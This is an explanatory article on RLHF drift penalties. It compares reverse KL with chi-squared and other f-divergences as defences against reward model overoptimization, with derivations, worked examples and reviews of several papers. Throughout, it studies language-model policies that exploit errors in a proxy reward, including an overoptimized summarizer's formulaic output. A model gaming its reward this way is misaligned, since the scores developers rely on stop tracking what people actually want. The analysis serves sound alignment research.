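# Does the choice of divergence matter once a reverse KL penalty is well tuned?

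## Reward models, drift penalties and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually start from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores only estimate what people want, so a language model trained hard enough to raise them ends up writing bad text that still scores highly. To prevent this, developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from the starting model. Almost all of them compute the penalty with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Since about 2023 researchers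 have been trying other measures, and they disagree about whether any of them prevents the problem better than a well-tuned reverse KL penalty.

### From preference pairs to a penalized objective

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, and the model before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which one a person preferred. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) released about 65,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels are noisy. On a sample of the comparisons, the study's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

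The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions. To fit the model, developers train a neural network that outputs a single number by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response of a pair and y_l is the other. The fitted network supplies the proxy reward.

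Training the policy then means solving

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where both averages run over responses that the trained policy π itself produces. The penalty coefficient β sets how much proxy reward a unit of drift must earn to be worth it. In practice the training code subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's score and passes the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model learned its scores.

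The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential in its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The exponential applies to the proxy's mistakes as much as to real quality. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.69 points in a response's favour raises its probability relative to other responses about a thousandfold.

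Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows from this solution in three lines.

1. Solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Put that into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels: P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).
3. Write the trainable policy π in place of π_opt and minimize −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))] over the preference pairs.

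The third line is an ordinary classification loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Methods that use such a loss are called direct preference methods. Their proxy reward is implicit (β times the log-ratio), and it can be wrong in the same ways as a separate reward model.

### Five ways to measure drift

Reverse KL belongs to a family called f-divergences. Write u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that u = 1 means training has left a response's probability alone, u = 10 means the response has become ten times likelier, and u = 0 means the policy has stopped giving it. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy:

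D_f(π‖π_ref) = E[f(u)], averaging under π_ref.

Each choice of f penalizes departures from the reference policy differently. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which extended DPO to other divergences, lists the first four functions below. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists those four and the fifth.

| Divergence | f(u) | What it punishes most |
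|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | Responses that have become likelier, at a rate that grows only with the logarithm of u |
| Forward KL | −log u | Responses that the reference policy gave and the trained policy has nearly abandoned |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | Neither extreme very much; the charge has a ceiling in both directions |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | Responses that have become many times likelier |
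| Mixed chi-squared | (u − 1)² + u log u | The same large increases, with extra resistance to pushing a probability all the way to zero |

Conventions vary enough to cause confusion. The table's Jensen–Shannon entry is twice the textbook quantity. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of one half in front of chi-squared, so its mixed penalty gives the KL part relatively more weight than the table's does. The meanings of "forward" and "reverse" also depend on which distribution is treated as fixed. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) measures from the model to a target distribution, and shows that either −log t or t log t can generate the same KL, depending on the order of the arguments. When the reference policy is treated as fixed, forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π).

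Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's responses, so responses it has dropped hardly count, and the policy can concentrate on a few. Wang and colleagues call this mode-seeking. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes infinite if the trained policy gives any of them zero probability, which makes it mass-covering. Much of the interest in other divergences comes from this difference and has little to do with exploited rewards. According to *ARMOR* (2026), studies that change the divergence when training on tasks with checkable answers mostly aim to preserve diversity or improve exploration. A divergence might well do either without helping against a faulty reward.

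For faulty rewards the interesting case is a response that has become much likelier. How much of a divergence belongs to any one response is partly a matter of bookkeeping, because u averages to 1 under π_ref, and adding a multiple of u − 1 to f therefore moves charges between responses while leaving the total alone. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write reverse KL and chi-squared in a form that treats every response alike. With the constants removed, an unchanged response costs nothing and no change earns a credit. The same bookkeeping for all five gives these charges each time the trained policy produces the response, before multiplying by β:

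| Divergence | 2 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 1.40 | 5.91 |
| Forward KL | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 0.50 | 8.10 | 998 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.69 | 9.50 | 1,004 |

The size of the numbers in a row means little because β rescales the whole row. This is also why β = 0.1 restrains the policy by different amounts under different divergences. But β can't change the row's shape. If the chi-squared row is scaled down to match reverse KL at a tenfold increase, its penalty is less than half that of reverse KL for a doubling and about 29 times as large for a thousandfold increase. Under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, by contrast, further increases past a certain point add almost nothing to the penalty.

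A rare response shows the difference between reverse KL and chi-squared most clearly. Suppose training raises its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. That adds about 0.006 to reverse KL and about 1 to chi-squared. Small chi-squared implies small reverse KL, as Huang and colleagues note, but the converse is false. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which defines chi-squared without the factor of one half, derives that the average of u² under the reference distribution equals 1 + χ². This also equals the average of u over the trained policy's own responses, which theorists call the coverage coefficient. It measures how many times likelier the policy's typical output has become, and when it is large, data from the reference policy provide little information about that output.

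### What overoptimization looks like

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizing policies against one reward model, with penalties from strong to weak, and had people compare the policies' summaries with ones written by the Reddit posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

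One post came from a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the poster's own summary was just that. The overoptimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with a string of question marks and a complaint about negative effects on fitness, and ends with an obscenity and "pls". The policy used the same formula for posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a forgotten Netflix password, repeating the misspellings, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the closing plea. The summaries mostly keep the gist of each post, which is perhaps part of how the formula kept its score. These are extreme examples, from a policy with a reverse KL of about 250 from its starting point.

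The reward for "stubbornly postponees" was unintended. The reward model had been trained on a modest number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, and its scores far outside that range were unreliable. It may also have been systematically biased. A later, larger reward model from the same project favoured longer summaries. When a human edit had improved a summary by shortening it, that model preferred the edited version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

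Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Having people judge every checkpoint is expensive, so most experiments replace the true reward with the score of a larger reward model, called the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this method.

### Two positions

Some researchers argue that reverse KL has the wrong shape for preventing overoptimization. Huang and colleagues call it "too weak to prevent overfitting" and propose χPO, a version of DPO that replaces log u in the loss with u + log u, which corresponds to a mixed chi-squared penalty. They claim that raising β, which strengthens the reverse KL penalty, doesn't substitute for changing its shape. They construct an example in which every β leaves DPO either exploiting the reward's errors or staying so close to the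 reference policy that it misses improvements the data support, while χPO has a setting that avoids both. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar recommendation in reinforcement learning, where they prove a lower bound on true reward that contains chi-squared. Wu and colleagues also attribute overoptimization to sparse data, which force the reward model to extrapolate, and the policy moves to where the model overestimates the reward.

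On this view, the divergence determines how a policy distributes its drift across responses. Two policies can be equally far from the reference by some overall measure, even though one made many responses somewhat likelier and the other made a few a thousand times likelier. If the proxy's worst errors are on responses that the reference policy almost never gave, the second policy will have picked up more of those errors and should have the lower true reward. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Chi-squared has no particular advantage when a reward model overrates slightly longer answers that are all common under the reference policy.

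Skeptics can accept the results in the tables and still doubt that the choice of divergence matters after training. Gao and colleagues varied the weight of a reverse KL penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so the penalty acted much like early stopping, though they warned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. A chi-squared penalty may be just another way to limit drift, in which case a reported win for chi-squared would mean that the reverse KL penalty had been set too low. This extrapolates from their experiment, which varied the strength of one divergence but did not test another.

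Some support comes from related work on direct preference methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave a set of these methods the same pipeline and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Many published advantages disappeared, and after tuning every method did about as well as DPO or worse. They varied the form of the loss but not the divergence, so the result is not direct evidence about chi-squared, but it does show how easily an undertuned baseline can make another method look better.

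Distinguishing between the two positions requires a sweep over a wide range of β for each divergence, because a single pair of runs gives only two points, which will usually differ in drift. Every run should start from the same reference policy and use the same proxy reward, with the remaining hyperparameters tuned separately for each divergence. Gold reward can then be plotted against drift, using one measure of drift for all the runs. If the curves coincide to within the variation between random seeds, switching divergence has the same effect as changing β. If the chi-squared curve lies above the reverse KL curve at the same drift, the shape of the chi-squared penalty has an effect that adjusting β under reverse KL can't reproduce. A gap that appears only after reverse KL has passed its peak matters little to anyone able to stop at the peak, but a higher peak would be useful however well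 the baseline is tuned.

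## The reward–drift frontier and what it means to move along it

Take a set of training runs that share a reference policy, a proxy reward and a pool of prompts, and save the policy at many points in each run. Every saved policy π has a drift D(π) and an average gold reward G(π), counted from the reference policy's average so that the untrained model scores zero. The reward–drift frontier of the set is

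F(k) = the largest G(π) among saved policies with D(π) = k.

Adding runs to the set can raise F but can't lower it, so the method with the larger hyperparameter search has an advantage. F at k is computed only from policies whose drift equals k. If it included every policy with drift up to k, F could never fall as k increased, so it couldn't show overoptimization, which is the stretch where F falls. In practice no two policies have exactly the same drift, so researchers draw a smooth curve through the points.

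One penalty can improve on another in three ways. It can raise the curve, so that the policy earns more gold reward at the same drift. It can raise the peak, the highest gold reward anywhere on the curve. Or it can leave the curve unchanged and make training settle at a safer point on it.

Whether one curve lies above another depends on how drift is measured, but each curve's peak reward is the same under any measure. Stopping at a safer point is somewhat useful to developers who have no gold reward and can't see where the peak is. But they still have to choose β, and choosing a good β takes roughly the same knowledge as choosing a good stopping point.

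There is also a limit to how far any method can raise the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes that the reference policy chooses among responses without regard to these rewards. For any t > 0, a policy at reverse KL k then gains at most k/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2k)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2k). A similar argument gives a limit of σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) for M preference comparisons, where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Under these very stylized assumptions, both limits hold for every training method, so a new divergence can only close some of the gap between them and the curve that reverse KL already reaches.

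### The curves that started the dispute

Gao and colleagues used the large gold model in place of people to score pairs of answers, always labeling the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy separately with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They scored the results with the gold model. Their PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in the sweep described below.

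Write d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). Two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

- PPO: R = d(α − b·log d)
- Best-of-n: R = d(α − b·d)

The constants α and b differ for each method and proxy. (The paper writes β for b, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) Roughly, α sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under PPO, larger proxy models left α about the same and reduced b. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If they are right, a penalty that kept the policy away from such responses should lower b, which is the kind of improvement that advocates of chi-squared hope for.

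Under PPO, R peaks where its derivative, α − b·log d − b, is zero. At that point log d = α/b − 1, and substituting this into the formula gives R = b·d. If α = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, then at the peak log d = 1.5, d is about 4.5, the KL is about 20 and the gold reward is about 1.8. With further training, the gold reward falls back to zero at log d = 2.5, a KL of about 148.

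The top of this curve is quite flat. At x times the peak's d, gold reward is x(1 − log x) times its peak value, whatever α and b are. Stopping at half the ideal KL therefore loses about 5% of the attainable gain, and stopping at twice the ideal KL loses about 8%. Training under two penalties can stop at rather different drifts and still reach nearly the same gold reward. A difference of a few percent between two penalties may only mean that training stopped slightly further from the peak under one of them.

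Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying candidates against their data, and they have no derivation for them. The PPO formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but the finite-slope variants they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the PPO formula to direct preference methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and got half the error of a quadratic fit.

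PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different optimization methods. Within one method, plotting reward against KL gave clean curves, so KL is a reasonable measure for the penalty sweep, which uses only one method.

### The penalty sweep

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy against the same reward model under several weights on the reverse KL penalty, including zero. Without a penalty, KL grew throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a strong penalty, it levelled off. When they plotted gold reward against KL, the penalized runs followed the same curve as the unpenalized one but stopped earlier along it, which is why they describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

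At a given KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but the same gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. Because the penalty raised only the proxy reward in this setting, Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other experiments.

They warned that they had seen evidence the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and that they had mostly used PPO's defaults. They also pointed out that PPO without a KL penalty is still somewhat regularized, because its objective implicitly penalizes each update for moving away from a recent version of the policy. This controls how fast the policy changes and indirectly makes the KL from the reference policy grow much more slowly. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

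Readers raised this point in a forum thread that Leo Gao started as leogao. One had expected the penalty to differ from early stopping and found the proxy curves shocking. This reader argued that if penalized and unpenalized runs have different proxy rewards at the same KL, they must be different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. With a good enough proxy, the gold scores should differ too, because a policy that earns more from an almost perfect proxy also earns more gold reward. The reply was only a guess. Runs with a higher penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL, and perhaps the extra steps "do something weird", such as exploiting the proxy further.

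Another reader asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence. One of the authors answered that the gold curves overlapped, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier. The author was less confident in this than in the paper's other results. Some other hyperparameters had not produced the overlap, although it had reappeared in other environments. Nobody had data on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped policy resemble each other at the same KL.

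### Reverse KL wins on proxy reward by construction

The higher proxy reward is easier to explain than the thread suggests. The exact solution under a reverse KL penalty, π_β, is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof that this solution is unique. Three steps can show why it is unique and what that implies at a fixed KL.

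1. For any policy π, substituting the definition of π_β gives E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β), where the average runs over responses from π.
2. The last KL is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π_β are the same. So π_β is the only policy that maximizes the left-hand side.
3. Now let π be some other policy with the same KL from the reference as π_β. Their penalties are equal, so π must have the lower average proxy reward.

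No policy, including any that a chi-squared penalty could produce, can beat π_β on proxy reward at π_β's own reverse KL. We should therefore expect a chi-squared run to have a lower proxy reward than a reverse KL run at equal reverse KL. If it has a higher one, the reverse KL run can't have reached its optimum. This probably also explains the proxy curves in the sweep, because a penalized run that settles at some KL comes close to the highest proxy reward possible there, while an unpenalized run passes through the same KL without settling.

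None of this constrains gold reward, since gold reward does not appear in the proof. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a case in which the proxy's optimum does very badly on gold reward. The reference policy almost always gives a good response, but with a small probability it gives one of many bad responses, all of which the proxy overrates equally. If the bad responses have a total probability of 0.1% under the reference policy and the proxy scores each of them one point above the good one, π_β at β = 0.1 gives a bad response 96% of the time.

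A different divergence wouldn't help in that example. Any f-divergence treats all the bad responses alike, so a penalty can control only their total probability. With three kinds of response, the curves for different divergences can separate. In the invented example below, the reference policy almost never gives the overrated response.

| Response | Reference policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward | π_β at β = 0.3 | Alternative policy |
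|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.9% | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| Good | 10.0% | 1 | 1 | 62.5% | 89.8% |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 2 | −1 | 17.5% | 0% |

Both policies have a reverse KL of 1.75 from the reference. π_β has the higher proxy reward, 0.97 to 0.90, because it maximizes proxy reward at that KL, but its gold reward is lower, 0.45 to 0.90. If the rare response really deserved its score of 2, π_β would have the higher gold reward too, 0.97 to 0.90. Which policy is better at a fixed KL therefore depends on where the proxy's errors are. Someone who knew the gold rewards picked the alternative policy, so the example shows that better policies can exist at the same drift, but not whether any penalty would find them.

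*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a broader objection to KL penalties. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference, but training still maximizes a faulty proxy, and on this view developers would do better to correct the reward. The objection applies equally to a limit on chi-squared divergence.

### What a sweep of β can rule out

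In the sweep, changing the penalty's strength, β, doesn't move the gold curve. That alone doesn't establish that changing the penalty's shape, by choosing a different divergence, would also have no effect on the curve.

One problem is that changing β could hardly have moved the curve. Each β has one exact solution, and the KL of that solution rises as β falls. If every run reached its exact solution, two values of β couldn't give different gold rewards at the same KL, so all the runs would fall on a single curve. A chi-squared penalty generally leads to different policies, which a reverse KL penalty doesn't produce at any β.

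The unfinished runs are more informative because they passed through policies that differed in proxy reward at the same KL but still matched in gold reward. Gold reward therefore followed KL even when the policies differed, which supports the skeptics. The evidence is limited, though, because all those policies came from PPO with the same settings and may have been similar.

Later work has not settled the original result. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for an algorithm that learns the value of each next token. The two algorithms produced nearly the same curve of reward against KL on two standard datasets. The reward is a reward model's score on held-out prompts, so the match is mainly evidence that the two algorithms optimize about equally well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, states that a higher KL penalty reduces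 overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. That contradicts the sweep, in which penalized runs had the same gold reward at a given KL and a wider gap between proxy and gold. Given the warning about hyperparameters, the two findings could both be true in different setups.

The newest study with a gold model is also inconclusive. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the exact reverse KL solution, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Peak gold reward grew with the square root of log M under both. They trained no policies, so they couldn't compare unfinished runs with penalized ones.

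Other experiments kept reverse KL and changed something besides its coefficient. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference for the penalty at regular intervals. They trained small models to summarize Reddit posts with GRPO, a relative of PPO that rates each answer against other answers to the same prompt. For Pythia 1B, the smaller of their two Pythia models, resets beat every fixed penalty weight they tried when gold reward was plotted against KL from the initial policy. The gold model preferred Pythia 1B's summaries to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also did clearly better for two of the three other models and were about level for the last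 (82.0% against 82.5%).

This result is awkward for both sides because resets don't change the ideal solution. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i rounds the exact optimum is the one a fixed reference would give at β/i. In theory, then, resets only move the policy along the reverse KL curve, but in practice they moved it off the curve. Lowering the penalty to β/i on the same schedule, with the reference fixed, improved on a constant penalty but didn't match the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the training dynamics. Late in each round, the gradients shrink and the proxy becomes more accurate on the responses the policy is then producing.

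So the gold curve can move even when the formula for the optimum implies it shouldn't. This weakens the case for generalizing from Gao and colleagues' sweep to all other regularizers. It also means that if a chi-squared run ended above the reverse KL curve, the cause might be the path training took rather than the shape of the penalty.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The listed search for Pythia 1B covered fixed weights only from 0.03 to 0.08, and resets need many more gradient steps. In a second set of experiments, on general instructions with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method and stopped each run early. Resets beat the ordinary penalty at one model size, 17.4% against 16.9%, and lost at the other two, 27.1% against 27.6% and 49.2% against 52.8%.

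Some theory supports the idea that the route matters. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study a basic policy-gradient method, the ancestor of PPO. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six, but training drives that probability almost to zero while average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. If a KL penalty towards the starting model is weak enough to let the policy get close to the best reward, the collapse can still happen, and if the penalty is strong, the policy stays far from the best reward. Repeatedly resetting the reference avoids both outcomes. The reward in their problem is the true one, so the theorem is about losing good answers, not exploiting errors in the reward. Still, PPO implicitly pulls the policy towards a recent version of itself,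 and the theorem offers one reason why such a pull might do things that a fixed reference can't. Whether this accounts for what Gao and colleagues saw is unknown.

The clearest departure from the KL curve comes from a method that doesn't measure distance from the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model to predict, alongside its scores, which next tokens occur in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, the method assigns the lowest possible value to any token outside that set and leaves the other values unchanged. In the paper's setup, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they didn't. With ordinary KL penalties at several strengths, gold reward started falling at fairly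 small KL, while with the new method it was still rising at larger KL.

This is close to the mechanism that advocates of chi-squared have in mind, since both methods are meant to keep the policy away from responses on which the reward model has little data. But Dai and colleagues' method learns from the preference data which responses those are, whereas a chi-squared penalty uses only the reference policy's probabilities. Those probabilities are a good guide to where data is scarce when the reference policy, or one much like it, generated the responses that people compared.

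## What a change of divergence does to the optimal policy

In the invented example with three responses, a hand-picked policy earned twice the gold reward of the reverse KL optimum at the same drift. Whether another penalty could lead to such a policy depends on that penalty's optimum, which has a general formula for f-divergences.

### The optimum for a general f

For a single prompt, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

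Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the probabilities must add up to 1 and none may be negative. Wang and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for maximizing under constraints. Write u(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y), as before, and f′ for the derivative of f.

1. Attach a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and a multiplier α(y) ≥ 0 to the condition that π(y) isn't negative. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives r(y) − β·f′(u(y)) − λ + α(y) = 0.
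2. At the optimum, α(y) can be positive only where π(y) = 0. So every response that the policy still gives satisfies f′(u(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β.
3. If f is strictly convex, f′ always increases and has an inverse. Therefore u(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).
4. Raising λ lowers the ratios, so only one value of λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can find it by repeated bisection.

Each prompt has its own λ, while β is the same for all of them. Under reverse KL the inverse is an exponential, so subtracting λ inside it is the same as dividing by a constant outside it, which is the Z(x) in the earlier formula. For the other divergences, λ has to stay inside the inverse.

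The table lists the results for the five divergences. From here on, chi-squared includes the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use, both alone and in the mixed penalty.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Value of f′ near u = 0 | Optimal ratio u, with z = (r − λ)/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | −∞ | exp(z − 1) |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞ | −1/z, with z below 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | 1/(2·exp(−z) − 1), with z below log 2 |
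| Chi-squared | u − 1 | −1 | 1 + z, or 0 if z is below −1 |
| Mixed chi-squared | u + log u | −∞ | the solution of u + log u = z |

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that the same formula describes the policy with the highest average reward at a fixed divergence budget, as long as the budget is too small for the policy to give only top-scoring responses. The earlier proof that a reverse KL penalty gives the highest proxy reward at a given reverse KL is one case of this result. Likewise, a mixed chi-squared penalty gives the highest proxy reward at a given mixed chi-squared divergence.

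The formula also implies that, under any of these penalties, u depends on the response only through its proxy reward within a given prompt. Two responses with the same proxy reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, even if the reference policy gave one a probability of one half and the other one in a million. A response with a higher proxy reward never gets a smaller factor. No f-divergence penalty on that proxy can therefore produce the hand-picked policy, which dropped the overrated response, despite its having the highest proxy reward, and kept the other two.

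At the same reverse KL of 1.75, the mixed chi-squared optimum gives the plain response 10.1% of the time, the good one 87.8% and the overrated one 2.1%. Its gold reward is 0.86, close to the hand-picked policy's 0.90. The best gold reward reverse KL achieves at any β in this example is 0.49.

### The condition at zero

Step 3 works only if f′ can take the value (r − λ)/β. Under pure chi-squared, the derivative u − 1 never falls below −1. If a response's reward is more than β below λ, no positive ratio u gives the required value, and the optimal policy assigns the response zero probability. Under reverse KL, log u falls without limit as u approaches zero, so every reward, however low, has a matching positive ratio.

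In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when this problem arises. For a continuous f that is smooth above zero and whose derivative has a limit at zero, the DPO derivation works if and only if f′(u) tends to −∞ as u approaches 0. The same condition determines whether the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability. f doesn't need to be convex. For example, (log u)²/2 meets the condition but isn't convex. However, its derivative rises and then falls, so step 3 no longer gives a unique ratio.

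Direct preference methods need the condition because they recover the reward from the policy, using r = β·f′(u) + λ, and λ has to cancel between the two responses in a pair, as Z(x) does in DPO. If a response has probability zero, the formula also includes the multiplier α(y) from step 1, which doesn't cancel because it differs between responses. We can then infer only that the response's reward was below some threshold.

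Huang and colleagues add the KL term to chi-squared for this reason. They call it a barrier that keeps probabilities positive. It has no other role in their guarantees, which are the same for any KL weight above 0 and up to 1. A developer who trains a separate reward model and then runs reinforcement learning doesn't need the barrier and can use pure chi-squared.

The derivatives of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon have upper limits, 0 and log 2 respectively, so λ has to be high enough to keep even the best-scoring response within the limit. This doesn't remove any response, but the ratio of a top-scoring response can become very large as its reward approaches the limit.

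### How fast the ratio grows with reward

Under reverse KL, the ratio u grows exponentially with the proxy reward. Under mixed chi-squared, u + log u grows linearly with it, so u itself grows roughly linearly when it is well above 1, where the logarithm adds little. The logarithm dominates when u is well below 1, so the policy makes low-scoring responses less likely much as it would under reverse KL.

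A bound on the ratio follows in a few steps. Suppose that the proxy rewards for a prompt span a range R_max. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and there u + log u is at most 1. For any other response, u + log u can be larger by at most R_max/β. If u is above 1, then log u is positive, and therefore

u ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

Under reverse KL, the same argument bounds log u instead, so ratios can be as large as exp(R_max/β). Huang and colleagues show that neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible ratio is 11 under mixed chi-squared and about 22,000 under reverse KL.

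That comparison favors mixed chi-squared, because the same β gives it a stronger penalty. For a fairer comparison, we can set each β so that a response scoring 1 becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If almost all of the reference policy's responses score 0 and a very few score higher, this takes β = 0.43 for reverse KL and 0.088 for mixed chi-squared.

| Proxy reward of a rare response | Ratio under reverse KL | Ratio under mixed chi-squared |
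|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 31 |

Mixed chi-squared boosts moderately good responses more than reverse KL does and holds back only those with exceptional scores, so it isn't simply the more cautious of the two. Which effect matters more for gold reward depends on how reliable the exceptional scores are.

Forward KL has the opposite effect. With β set to 1.11 by the same rule, a response scoring 0.5 becomes only 1.8 times as likely as under the reference policy, but a response scoring 2 makes up 44% of the policy's output, no matter how rare it was under the reference policy. So although forward KL is mass-covering, it offers almost no protection against a rare response with an inflated score.

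### A new divergence as a reshaped reward

Take any policy that gives every response some probability, and use log u as the reward. With β = 1, the reverse KL optimum for that reward is π_ref·exp(log u), which is the policy itself. Every such policy is therefore the reverse KL optimum for some reward, which on its own says nothing about divergences. It becomes useful when combined with the general formula, because u is then a known function of the proxy reward:

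h(r) = log (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β).

Training on a reward r with an f-divergence penalty has the same optimal policy as training on a reshaped reward h(r) with a reverse KL penalty. Zhang and Ba (2026) derive h for a range of divergences in *EMA Policy Gradient*, a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning and search tasks. Under forward KL, h is convex and stretches the differences between high rewards, while under pure chi-squared it is a logarithm and compresses them. Huang and colleagues work in the other direction and prove that any policy is the optimum under an f-divergence penalty for the reward β·f′(u).

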